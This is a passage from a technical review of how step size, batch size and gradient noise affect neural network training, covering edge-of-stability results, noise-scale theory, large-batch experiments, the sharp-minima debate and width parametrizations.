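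Measuring the sharpness after training is also a poor way to compare the landscapes of two networks. At a shared step size of 0.01, a narrow network and a wide one may both end up near 200 even if their landscapes differ greatly. The same narrow network might have ended near 100 with a step size of 0.02. But not every network reaches the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues saw less progressive sharpening in shallower networks, in wider networks and on easier tasks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* adds that the sharpness rises only if the level where it would settle is above its initial value.

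### The edge of stability in SGD

Cohen and colleagues' precise results apply only to full-batch gradient descent. They found that the sharpness did not always settle in SGD, although large steps and small batches kept it lower. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) measured batch sharpness instead of full-batch sharpness, which they argue is the wrong quantity to watch. Batch sharpness is the curvature of a batch's own loss in the direction of that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. In image classifiers trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, it rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size they tried. The full-batch sharpness settled below that level, and it settled lower with smaller batches.

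Gradient noise makes the weights swing even in a flat valley, so swings alone do not show that curvature limits training. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguished the two causes by changing the step size or batch size partway through a run. If noise alone causes the swings, a slightly larger step size makes them slightly bigger, but if the network is at a stability limit, the loss spikes and the weights move to a flatter region. After batch sharpness had reached 2/η, a larger step size or a smaller batch caused such spikes, even though the full-batch sharpness was below both the old and the new value of 2/η.

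When the step size was lowered, sharpening resumed, but the full-batch sharpness settled lower than it would have if the whole run had used the smaller step size. The final curvature therefore depends on earlier step sizes as well as the last one.

Liao and colleagues explain why noise lowers the full-batch sharpness. Let α be the rate at which training sharpens the valley and β the strength with which swings flatten it. If x is the displacement along the steepest direction, the sharpness changes on average by η(α − ½β E[x²]) per update, so it levels off when E[x²] = 2α/β. Without noise, the swings reach this size only at a sharpness of about 2/η. Gradient noise with variance V along this direction enlarges the swings, so they reach the same size at a lower sharpness. The predicted gap is

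ηβV/(4α)

V is proportional to 1/B, so the gap should be too. Liao and colleagues trained a fully connected network with a step size of 0.01, which puts the threshold 2/η at 200. They measured a sharpness of 207.8 for full-batch training, 207.4 for batches of 1,000 and 190.8 for batches of 50. The gap shrank roughly as B to the power −1.27, somewhat faster than predicted. In a convolutional network, the sharpness was about 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50. Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law in their own runs. They measured the gap from 2/η, while Liao and colleagues measured it from the full-batch result, which may explain part of the disagreement.

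Momentum makes the threshold depend on batch size. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that batch sharpness settles near 2(1 − m)/η for small batches and 2(1 + m)/η for large ones. With m = 0.9, as in Neal and colleagues' experiments, these are 0.2/η and 3.8/η, a nineteenfold difference. The small-batch threshold is the one expected for SGD without momentum at a step size of η/(1 − m). Momentum therefore increases the curvature that full-batch training can tolerate and reduces it for small batches.

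These experiments used small image classifiers, but Meterez and colleagues looked for the stability limit in a language model. They trained it with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and tuned the overall step size for each batch size. At several points in training, they froze Adam's adjustments, made a quadratic approximation of the loss, and ran SGD on it with step sizes and batch sizes from one quarter to four times those used in training. The step size used in training was sometimes unstable, but half that step size never was. The stability limit depended on the ratio η/B at batch sizes of 1 and 64, and on η alone at 1,024, as the formula for batches of differing curvature predicts. They first had to discard the 1% of text sequences with the most extreme curvature, because otherwise almost every setting diverged.

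The tuned step sizes were therefore within about a factor of two of a stability limit. This does not show that tuning finds the limit, because progressive sharpening can lower the limit to the step size in use. A step size can still be too large for the curvature to adapt. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports that the largest peak step sizes took language models well past the estimated limit, and that those runs ended with a higher loss. It found that models trained at the limit only above a certain batch size. Meterez and colleagues suggest that Cai and colleagues reached a similar finding because their test runs lasted at most 50 updates, which at small batch sizes process too little text to reveal an instability.

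### The noise scale

The papers Neal and colleagues cite for their first premise, which concerns noise, approximate SGD with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes motion under a steady force plus continual random jolts. This approximation can work if each update is small, because the path of the weights then looks almost continuous. Smith and Le used it in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) to combine the step size, batch size and training set size into one number.

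They work with the summed loss C, which is N times the average loss, and write

dθ/dt = −dC/dθ + noise

The noise builds up variance at a rate gF. Here F is the covariance of the gradients of single examples, and g is the noise scale. To find g, they match the equation to a single SGD update:

1. On average, an update moves the weights by −(η/N) dC/dθ, so it corresponds to a time of η/N in the equation.
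2. Over that time, the noise in the equation builds up a variance of gFη/N.
3. The noise in a real update has variance η²F(1/B − 1/N), which is zero if the batch is the whole training set.
4. Setting the two variances equal gives g = η(N/B − 1).

If the batch is much smaller than the training set, this is close to ηN/B. Momentum amplifies the effect of each gradient, and the result becomes

g = ηN/(B(1 − m))

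A step size of 1, a batch size of 30, a training set of 1,000 examples and a momentum of 0.9 give a noise scale of about 333. Doubling both the step size and the batch size leaves the noise scale unchanged.

The noise scale g does not depend on the network's width or depth, so it is the same for every network in a fixed-step comparison with the same data, batch size and momentum. Neal and colleagues say that gradient noise differs between network sizes. With g equal, that difference must come from F, which depends on the network and its current weights.

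### Smith and Le's test

If some level of noise is best for test accuracy, then the best batch size should be proportional to the step size. Smith and Le tested this on a network with one hidden layer of 800 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images with a momentum of 0.9 and no regularization. At a step size of 1, training failed with batches smaller than about 10. Above that size, test accuracy rose to a peak and then fell as the batch grew, even though larger batches give more accurate gradients.

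They then repeated the experiment at other step sizes, using 10,000/η updates each time so that runs with small steps could travel as far as runs with large ones. The best batch size was proportional to the step size across two orders of magnitude. Peak accuracy stayed about the same up to a step size of about 3, then dropped quickly. The best batch size was also proportional to the training set size once that exceeded about 20,000 images, and it grew with momentum roughly as 1/(1 − m).

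This is good evidence that test accuracy depends on matching the step size to the batch size, at least in this network. Neal and colleagues ran a similar small-data experiment, with one hidden layer, even fewer MNIST images and no weight decay. The lack of weight decay may matter, because penalizing large weights greatly reduced the advantage of small batches in Smith and Le's network. However, Smith and Le kept the width at 800 units throughout, so their test does not show whether the best noise scale changes with network size.

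The best step size could also be proportional to the batch size B for another reason. With small batches, differences in curvature make the stability limit proportional to B, so the best step size will be too if it is always a similar fraction of that limit. Smith and Le's result therefore supports scaling the step size and batch size together, but it does not show that the SDE is the correct explanation.

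### Larger batches instead of smaller steps

Experimenters often lower the step size during training. In the one-weight model, this allows fast progress early on and leaves less noise at the end. Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) reasoned in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* that if the goal is to reduce the noise scale, increasing the batch size should work equally well.

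"Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size" compared three schedules for training a wide ResNet, a convolutional network with skip connections, on CIFAR-10. The first divided the step size by five at set points in training. The second kept the step size constant and multiplied the batch size by five at the same points. The third increased the batch size at the first point and reduced the step size at later ones. With momentum of 0.9, all three had almost identical training and test curves when plotted against epochs. The schedules' curves also matched closely under each of plain SGD, Nesterov momentum, and Adam.

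Larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch, so these schedules can save time when many processors share the work. The researchers reduced the number of updates further by starting with larger steps and batches, and then by also raising the momentum. They capped the batch at 5,120 images, about a tenth of the training set, and lowered the step size once they reached that limit.

| Schedule | Updates | Median test accuracy over five further runs |
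|---|---|---|
| Step size falls | about 80,000 | 94.3% |
| Batch size grows | about 29,000 | 94.2% |
| Also five times the initial step and batch size | under 6,500 | 94.2% |
| Also momentum of 0.98 and a starting batch of 3,200 | under 2,500 | 93.5% |

The first three schedules were equally accurate, but the one with higher momentum was almost a percentage point less accurate. Smith and colleagues suggest that the reason is the time the running sum of gradients takes to build up and for old gradients to fade from it, which is about B/(N(1 − m)) epochs. This is about 0.03 epochs in the original schedule but 3.2 epochs with a momentum of 0.98 and a batch of 3,200, so the weights respond slowly to changes in the loss. Training can therefore differ between two settings with the same noise scale.

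The method also worked on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs. In two runs with a falling step size, a large convolutional network reached 78.7% and 77.8% accuracy after just over 14,000 updates. In two runs with a batch size that grew from 8,192 to 81,920, it reached 78.1% and 76.8% after fewer than 6,000 updates. Accuracy differed about as much between repeated runs as between the methods, so two runs of each are too few to rule out a small loss of accuracy.

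An experimenter comparing network sizes could therefore tune the batch size instead of the step size and control much of the same effect. If all the networks must share a batch size, the experimenter has to tune the step size for each one. But these experiments, like Smith and Le's, compared training schedules for a given network and did not vary its size.

### Where the approximation fails

The SDE is an approximation for small steps. Applied to the one-weight model, it gives a remaining loss of ησ²/(4B), without the factor 2 − ηλ that makes the true loss grow near the stability limit. With λ = 4, η = 0.6 and σ²/B = 1, the SDE predicts a remaining loss of 0.15, while the real updates diverge. Schmid and Murray restore the missing effect by keeping one more term. If s is the variance of the weight, their equation for the one-weight model changes it at the rate

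(ηλ² − 2λ)s + ησ²/B

once the variance is close to its long-run level. The usual SDE leaves out ηλ², and with it the instability at ηλ = 2. This is a serious omission for networks at the edge of stability, where ηλ is close to 2 in the steepest direction. It may also be why Smith and Le's rule broke down above a step size of about 3, which they put down to the error of treating separate steps as continuous motion.

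The SDE also treats noise as a term added to the full-batch gradient, which ignores how curvature varies from batch to batch. Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD, using batches of 16, with full-batch gradient descent plus artificial noise. Randomly reweighting the training examples, which also makes the curvature vary, kept the full-batch sharpness well below 2/η, as SGD did. Adding Gaussian noise did not, even when its variance for each weight matched that of SGD.

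Heavy-tailed noise causes a different problem because it can violate Smith and Le's assumption that the error in a batch gradient follows a bell curve. That assumption is reasonable for an average of many examples unless rare, extreme values dominate it. At the start of training, they found that the gradient of one weight had a distribution with two peaks across single examples, but was close to a bell curve across batches of 30. This is little evidence about later training, when repeated multiplication by random curvatures can create extreme values, as in the example where w² doubles on average while almost every run reaches zero.

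Schmid and Murray looked for this effect by training 256 copies of a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. At low and moderate noise, their equations predicted the total variance of the weights to within 10%. With smaller batches, the copies' losses had heavier tails and the predictions were less accurate. If the tails are heavy enough, the variance is infinite, and a noise scale defined by matching variances no longer describes the noise.

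Batch normalization, a common technique, violates another assumption. It rescales each unit's outputs using their mean and spread within the current batch, so an example's gradient depends on the other examples in the batch. Changing the batch size therefore changes the average gradient as well as the noise around it. Smith and colleagues avoided this on CIFAR-10 by normalizing within groups of 128 images, whatever the batch size. With ordinary batch normalization, two settings with the same ηN/B may train a network differently.

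## What large-batch and sharp-minimum studies show

Neal and colleagues' first premise is that good test accuracy depends on a step size that suits the noise in SGD. Most of the evidence for it comes from experiments on batch size. Larger batches have less gradient noise, so they should lower test accuracy if noise helps a network do well on new data. Several experimenters found that accuracy did fall. Others replied that it fell only because the experimenters had used a step size suited to small batches. Neal and colleagues make a similar objection to comparing widths at a shared step size.

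### Large batches and sharp minima

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with both a small batch of 256 examples and a large batch of 10% of the training set. That was 6,000 images for MNIST, 5,000 each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and about 72,000 examples for TIMIT, a set of speech recordings. They used the Adam optimizer, ran each setting five times from different starting weights, and trained until the loss stopped falling.

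Average training accuracy was above 98% in every setting, but the large batches always did worse on the test set.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 29 | 707 |
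| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 13 | 422 |

Hessian eigenvalues were too expensive to compute, so Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness by searching a small box around each solution for the highest training loss. Their measure is

100 × (highest loss in the box − loss at the solution) / (1 + loss at the solution)

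The box lets each weight x move by up to 0.001 × (|x| + 1). If the box is small enough, the measured sharpness depends on the largest Hessian eigenvalue. The large-batch solutions were roughly 9 to 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. These figures are approximate, because each search for the highest loss in the box ran for only ten iterations.

Keskar and colleagues' explanation has two parts. First, gradient noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima but not flat ones, so small batches end up in flat minima. Second, they argue that flat minima do better on new data because models with shorter descriptions generalize better, and the weights at a flat minimum need little precision and so take less information to write down.

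One experiment trained a network with a small batch for 100 epochs, saved the weights after each epoch, and started a large-batch run from each saved set. Runs that started from the first few epochs ended in sharp minima and were no more accurate than ordinary large-batch training, while runs that started later ended in flatter minima and were more accurate. This fits the idea that small-batch noise finds a wide valley early on and that a large batch can then settle in it.

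### The same step size for both batches

Keskar and colleagues report neither the step size used in their experiments nor a search for one. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) reviewed earlier studies' methods in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* and reported that Keskar and colleagues used the same step size for both batch sizes. The Keskar experiment was therefore a fixed-step comparison that varied batch size instead of network size.

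Going from 256 to 5,000 images at a fixed step size divides η/B by about 20. With a larger step size, the large batch would have kept more of the noise and might have been more accurate. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a large batch from that of a step size too small for it. Training until the loss stops falling does not solve this problem, because different step sizes can lead to different solutions.

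Shallue and colleagues also point out that all six networks used batch normalization. They presume that Keskar and colleagues normalized over the whole batch. If so, runs at the two batch sizes had slightly different training objectives.

### The ratio of step size to batch size

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, varied the step size as well as the batch size. Like Smith and Le, they approximate SGD by a stochastic differential equation, and from it they derive

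E(L) = (η/4B) · Tr(H)

Here E(L) is the average loss once SGD has settled around a minimum. Tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of its eigenvalues, so it measures the total curvature over all directions. The one-weight valley of the previous section leads to the same formula:

1. At small step sizes, noise of variance σ² leaves a loss of about ησ²/(4B) in each direction.
2. Assume that the variance of the noise in each direction equals the curvature λ in that direction.
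3. The loss in each direction is then ηλ/(4B).
4. Adding up all the directions replaces λ with Tr(H).

The derivation assumes small steps, a loss that is quadratic near the minimum and equals zero there, and a gradient covariance equal to the Hessian. The last assumption is reasonable if the network's predicted probabilities match those in the training data.

By this formula, if two solutions have the same average loss, the one trained with twice the ratio η/B has half the total curvature. The formula does not explain why SGD would end up at one minimum rather than another. To explain that, Jastrzębski and colleagues instead assume equal noise in every direction, a very small ratio η/B and an extremely long run. Under these assumptions, a higher ratio makes the width of a minimum matter more relative to its depth. But if two minima are equally deep, only their widths matter and the ratio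 has no effect. A large network can have many minima with zero training loss, so this argument does not explain why a higher ratio would favour the flatter ones.

Their experiments give better support. They trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, with step sizes from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000, and kept the networks that reached about 100% training accuracy. When the ratio of step size to batch size (η/B) was higher, the largest eigenvalue was smaller and validation accuracy was better. Networks with the same ratio had similar accuracy even if their step sizes and batch sizes differed.

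However, the ratio of step size to batch size never exceeded 0.0001 for the largest batch, 1,000, and never fell below 0.0002 for the smallest, 25. The grid therefore cannot show whether the largest batch would match the smallest at a large enough step size. In other experiments, Jastrzębski and colleagues multiplied the step size and batch size by the same factor. Training went much the same way until the factor became too large, which happened at a lower factor when the training set was smaller.

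They also replaced a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels with random ones and trained networks until they had memorized nearly all of them. Networks with a higher ratio still had better validation accuracy, so their advantage did not come from failing to fit the wrong labels.

The edge of stability may also explain why a higher ratio of step size η to batch size goes with flatter minima. Full-batch training often keeps the sharpness near 2/η, and smaller batches keep it lower still. A higher ratio could therefore lead to a flatter minimum and, for a separate reason, to better accuracy.

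Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, question the assumption that the gradient covariance equals the Hessian. They prefer a more general formula for the loss due to noise, which uses the trace of the gradient covariance instead of Tr(H). They trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with nine combinations of step size and batch size, five times each, and found that the Hessian's trace was 2.4 to 11.8 times as large as the covariance's. The formula with Tr(H) could therefore overestimate the loss due to noise about tenfold.

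Luo and Wang's measurements also give little support to the idea that higher ratios lead to flatter minima. At a batch size of 100, raising the step size from 0.08 to 0.5 increased the Hessian's trace from 22 million to 46 million, although the largest trace, 63 million, occurred at the lowest ratio. Luo and Wang cut the step size by a factor of 100 over each run, and sharpening can resume after such a cut, so the final traces may reveal little about the curvature earlier in training. Luo and Wang therefore object to the formula for curvature, but the ratio itself still matters, since runs with the same ratio had closely matching accuracy curves.

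### Scaling the step size with the batch

If the ratio of step size to batch size matters, a larger batch needs a larger step size. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) multiplied both by the same factor k in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*. They compare k small-batch updates, each with step size η, with a single update on the same examples. If the gradient hardly changes during the k updates, the single update with step size kη moves the weights about as far, in the same direction.

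They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs. For a batch 32 times the usual size, they compared several step sizes:

| Batch size | Step size | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (√32 times) | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 1.6 (16 times) | 24.27% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (32 times) | 23.74% |
| 8,192 | 6.4 (64 times) | 24.05% |

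An experimenter who left the step size at 0.1 would conclude that the large batch raises the error by 18 percentage points. With a step size of 3.2, the difference is 0.14 points, close to the random variation between runs. Most of the 18 points probably come from unfinished training, because 90 epochs with the large batch contain only one thirty-second as many updates as with the small batch.

The large batch also needed a warm-up, in which the step size rose steadily from 0.1 to 3.2 over the first five epochs. Without it, the validation error was 24.84% and the training error was higher too, so the problem was poor optimization rather than overfitting. With warm-up, the rule worked up to a batch size of about 8,000. At larger batch sizes, both training and validation error rose.

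The limit depends partly on the training method. In *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, Akiba and Suzuki (2017) trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs with a batch of about 32,000 and reached 74.9% accuracy. They changed the optimizer used during warm-up, the batch normalization and the step-size schedule. Their accuracy was still about 1.4 percentage points below Goyal and colleagues' result with a batch of 8,192.

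Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, tested possible causes of the accuracy gap by removing them one at a time. Their large batch was 4,096 and their small one was 128, or 256 for the wide ResNet. First they multiplied the step size by the square root of the increase in batch size, which keeps the covariance of one update constant because it is proportional to η²/B. Then they normalized within groups of 128 images instead of across the whole batch. Finally, they trained for more epochs, so that large-batch training made as many updates as small-batch training. Each column after "Large batch" in the table adds one change to those before it.

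| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | Larger step size | Grouped normalization | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
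| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

The larger step size alone recovered 40% to 60% of the accuracy lost with the large batch in five of the networks, and 16% in the wide ResNet. Hoffer and colleagues set this step size by a rule, so searching for the best one might have recovered more. When the large and small batches were trained for the same number of updates, the gap disappeared or nearly disappeared, but the large-batch runs processed up to 32 times as many examples.

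Hoffer and colleagues also found that continuing at a high step size improved the final accuracy even after the validation error seemed to have stopped falling. Keskar and colleagues' rule of stopping when the loss levels off may therefore end runs too early.

Neither scaling rule is reliable everywhere. The square-root rule did badly in Goyal and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. On CIFAR-10, Hoffer and colleagues found that the linear rule worked less well than the square-root rule, but Jastrzębski and colleagues found that linear scaling matched the small-batch learning curves more closely.

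### A separate search for every batch size

Shallue and colleagues tuned the step size, momentum and, for networks that used one, decay schedule separately at every batch size instead of using scaling rules. Most searches included 100 trials that did not diverge. If the best trial lay near the edge of the search range, they moved the range and searched again. They trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, dataset and optimizer.

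They mainly measured how many updates a network needed to reach a target error. In every case, doubling the batch size halved this number at first, then helped less, and eventually made no difference. The best effective step size, η/(1 − m), tended to rise with batch size, but it did not consistently follow either scaling rule and sometimes fell. Tuning the step size at one batch size and using a rule to set it for the others therefore favors batch sizes close to the tuned one.

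They attribute much of the disagreement between earlier studies to training budgets. Large batches do better when every batch size gets the same number of updates, because they process more data, while small batches do better when the number of epochs is fixed, because they make more updates. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they trained until accuracy levelled off, or nearly did, at every batch size. The remaining differences were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

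Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that larger batches harm performance on new data, but their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet complicate this conclusion. With batches above 16,384, the network could not reach the target error of 25% within the training budget until they added label smoothing, which trains a network on slightly softened versions of the correct answers to reduce overfitting. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no apparent effect at small ones. Small batches seem to provide some protection against overfitting that has to come from another method when batches are large.

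A poorly chosen step size can also hurt large batches more than small ones. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, halving the best step size raised the error by 0.53 percentage points at a batch size of 8,192 and by 0.32 points at 256. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence from Masters and Luschi that the range of stable step sizes shrinks as the batch grows. For a transformer language model, however, Shallue and colleagues found that larger batches had a smaller range of good settings when the number of epochs was fixed, but a larger range when the number of updates was fixed.

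### Noise-dominated and curvature-dominated training

Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, explain why a scaling rule can work at some batch sizes and fail at others. They distinguish two regimes:

- **Noise-dominated training** occurs with small batches. Gradient noise makes large steps harmful well before they become unstable. The best step size is proportional to the batch size, which keeps the ratio η/B constant. Smith, Elsen and De call this ratio the temperature. Momentum has little effect beyond multiplying the effective step size by 1/(1 − m).
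- **Curvature-dominated training** occurs with large batches. The best step size is close to the stability limit and stops rising with the batch size. The temperature therefore has to fall as the batch grows. Momentum helps because it damps the swings in steep directions and allows a larger effective step size.

A wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs showed both regimes. Without momentum, the best step size was proportional to the batch size up to about 512 and constant above that. Test accuracy was steady up to 512 and then fell. Momentum helped only above this size. In a small language model, the best step size rose with the square root of the batch size instead, perhaps because successive batches of text are not independent.

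In these runs, large batches also had fewer updates. To remove this disadvantage, Smith, Elsen and De used 9,765 updates for every batch size and searched for the best step size for each batch size.

| Batch size | Test accuracy | Final training loss | Best effective step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.5% | 0.232 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 94.5% | 0.107 | 8 |
| 2,048 | 94.9% | 0.058 | 8 |
| 4,096 | 94.7% | 0.025 | 16 |
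| 8,192 | 94.6% | 0.017 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 92.5% | 0.019 | 32 |
| 32,768 | 89.9% | 0.039 | 32 |

At a batch size of 16,384, the training loss was a third of what it was at 2,048, but test accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower. Neither too few updates nor a step size chosen for a smaller batch can explain this. Shorter runs at 16,384 were no more accurate, so the network had not simply trained for too long. This is the best evidence in the dispute that gradient noise itself can improve test accuracy.

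However, Smith, Elsen and De tuned only the initial step size and kept the momentum, the penalty on large weights and the shape of the decay schedule fixed. More regularization might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, as label smoothing did for Shallue and colleagues and a penalty on large weights did for Smith and Le. The best step size also jumps from 16 to 4 to 32 as the batch size doubles, which suggests the search results are less dependable at large batch sizes. Smith, Elsen and De chose step sizes by test accuracy and averaged the best 12 of 15 runs, which probably makes all the accuracies slightly too high but is unlikely to have caused a drop of 2.4 points.

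The benefit of noise varied greatly between tasks. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a larger wide ResNet fell from 80.2% at a batch size of 2,048 to 72.2% at 16,384. The language model's test perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 81.7 at a batch size of 64 to 92.2 at 256, even though its training perplexity fell. But on MNIST, the test error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, rose only from 2.91 at a batch size of 64 to 2.98 at 4,096.

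### Training loss and test accuracy favour different step sizes

In the one-weight model, which covers only training loss, the best step size gets smaller as training gets longer. Smith, Elsen and De measured how the best step sizes for training loss and for test accuracy each changed with the length of training.

A wide ResNet was trained at a fixed batch size of 64 for between 50 and 6,400 epochs. As the number of epochs increased 128-fold, the best step size for training loss fell by a factor of 16, but the best step size for test accuracy fell only by a factor of 2. Without batch normalization, the best step size for test accuracy did not change.

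A high temperature early in training may lead the network to solutions that do well on new data, however long the run is. One test of this explanation tuned the initial and final step sizes separately. As runs were lengthened beyond 400 epochs, the best initial step size for test accuracy stayed the same, while the best final step size kept falling.

An experimenter who tunes each network on training loss may choose a much smaller step size than one who tunes on validation accuracy, especially in long runs. The two could then disagree about how network size affects test error.

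The result does not rule out that Neal and colleagues' step-size searches were too short. If their networks behaved like the wide ResNet, the best step size would hardly have changed between the search and the much longer final runs. But the autoencoder was more like their networks, since it was fully connected and trained on MNIST. Its best step size for test error fell as training became longer, because at larger step sizes it overfitted before the schedule first lowered the step size.

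### Sharpness can change without changing the predictions

Keskar and colleagues' explanation also depends on flat minima doing better on new data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that rescaling the weights of a network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, can make its minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any of its predictions. For example, multiplying the weights coming into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing those going out by 10 leaves the network's output the same.

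A network with one hidden unit illustrates this. Suppose that it multiplies a positive input by u, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by v. For an input of 1 and a correct answer of 1, the loss is ½(uv − 1)² as long as u is positive. Every pair with uv = 1 fits the example exactly and gives the same predictions for all inputs. The largest Hessian eigenvalue at such a pair is u² + v²:

| u | v | Sharpness | Stability limit |
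|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | about 0.02 |

The second solution is 50 times as sharp as the first but has exactly the same test error. Sharpness alone therefore cannot determine how well a network does on new data.

Jastrzębski and colleagues accept that such solutions exist but argue that SGD does not tend to find them, and that among the solutions it does find, flatter ones tend to do better. In *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019) instead set out to define flatness in a way that rescaling does not affect. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) argues that several such measures, including this one, stay the same when whole layers are rescaled but can change when individual units are.

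Keskar and colleagues tried to improve large-batch training, and their results help test whether sharpness predicts accuracy. When they trained the deep CIFAR-10 network with altered copies of the training images, such as rotated or shifted ones, it reached 90.26% accuracy with the large batch and 89.82% with the small one. The large-batch solution still had a sharpness of 469, compared with 8.7 for the small-batch solution trained without the altered images.

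In another attempt, they penalized how far the weights moved at each update. Sharpness was at best a rough guide to accuracy in these experiments. The large-batch accuracy of the TIMIT network rose from 59.45% to 61.94%, while its sharpness tripled from 311 to 928. The MNIST network also became both sharper and more accurate. In the four convolutional networks, accuracy and sharpness moved in opposite directions, as the flat-minimum explanation predicts. But even there, the deep CIFAR-100 network came within 0.6 percentage points of its small-batch accuracy with a sharpness of 355 instead of 13.

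Sharpness still matters for choosing the step size, despite Dinh and colleagues' objection. In the example with one hidden unit, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 is stable near the first solution and unstable near the second, although the two solutions make identical predictions. An experimenter who doubts that flat minima generalize better therefore still has a good reason to tune the step size to the curvature.

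### From batch size to network size

Most of these experiments changed the batch size and kept the network the same. They give good evidence that a step size can suit one level of gradient noise but not another, and that a poorly matched step size can badly distort a comparison. Neal and colleagues' argument also depends on the best step size changing with width, which a comparison of batch sizes on one network cannot test.

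The best step size could depend on the network in both regimes. In curvature-dominated training it depends on the largest Hessian eigenvalue, and in noise-dominated training it depends on the gradient covariance. Changing the width might alter either quantity, both or neither. Two networks might also be in different regimes at the same batch size. When Smith, Elsen and De removed batch normalization from their wide ResNet, the accuracy of SGD without momentum began to fall at a batch size of about 8 instead of 512. This shows that the boundary between the regimes can move a long way, although the change was to the network's architecture rather than its size.

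A few results involve network size. Goyal and colleagues used the same step sizes for ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 8,192 raised the error by 0.14 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 0.28 for ResNet-101. They did not search for a better step size for ResNet-101, and the difference between the two increases is about as large as the variation between runs.

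Shallue and colleagues found that width had little effect on the largest useful batch size in fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST. Narrower transformers, however, could make use of larger batches than wider ones.

They also found that, at a batch size of 1,024, smaller transformers could train at larger step sizes without diverging. The fastest runs usually lay near the edge of the stable range, so the best step size for speed probably falls as these transformers grow. They did not see the same pattern for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so the stability limit would be a less reliable guide to the best step size there.

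## How the best step size changes with width

Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues measured how the best step size depends on width in *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019). They found that the best ratio of step size to batch size was about the same at every width for networks set up in the usual way, but proportional to width for networks set up in another common way. These results are consistent because the same step size has a different effect in the two kinds of network.

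### Two meanings of "the same step size"

Suppose a network uses a weight W but stores it as W = aV, where a is a fixed multiplier and training adjusts V. Write G for the slope of the loss with respect to W. A small change in V changes W by a times as much, so the slope with respect to V is aG. One SGD update with step size η then has these effects:

V → V − ηaG

W = aV → W − ηa²G

W moves exactly as it would if there were no multiplier and the step size were a²η. Momentum does not change this, because it only adds up past gradients.

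A parametrization is a rule for how starting weights, fixed multipliers and step sizes change with network size. In the standard parametrization, SGD trains the weights W directly, and the starting weights of a layer with n inputs have a variance proportional to 1/n. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) parametrization, named after a function that describes how very wide networks learn, sets W = V/√n and trains V, which starts with the same variance at every width. The starting variance of W is therefore proportional to 1/n under both rules. If two networks start with the same W, they follow the same path in training when the standard step size is 1/n times the NTK step size.

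| Shared step size | Equivalent at n = 100 | Equivalent at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in the NTK parametrization | 0.01 in the standard one | 0.001 in the standard one |
| 0.01 in the standard parametrization | 1 in the NTK one | 10 in the NTK one |

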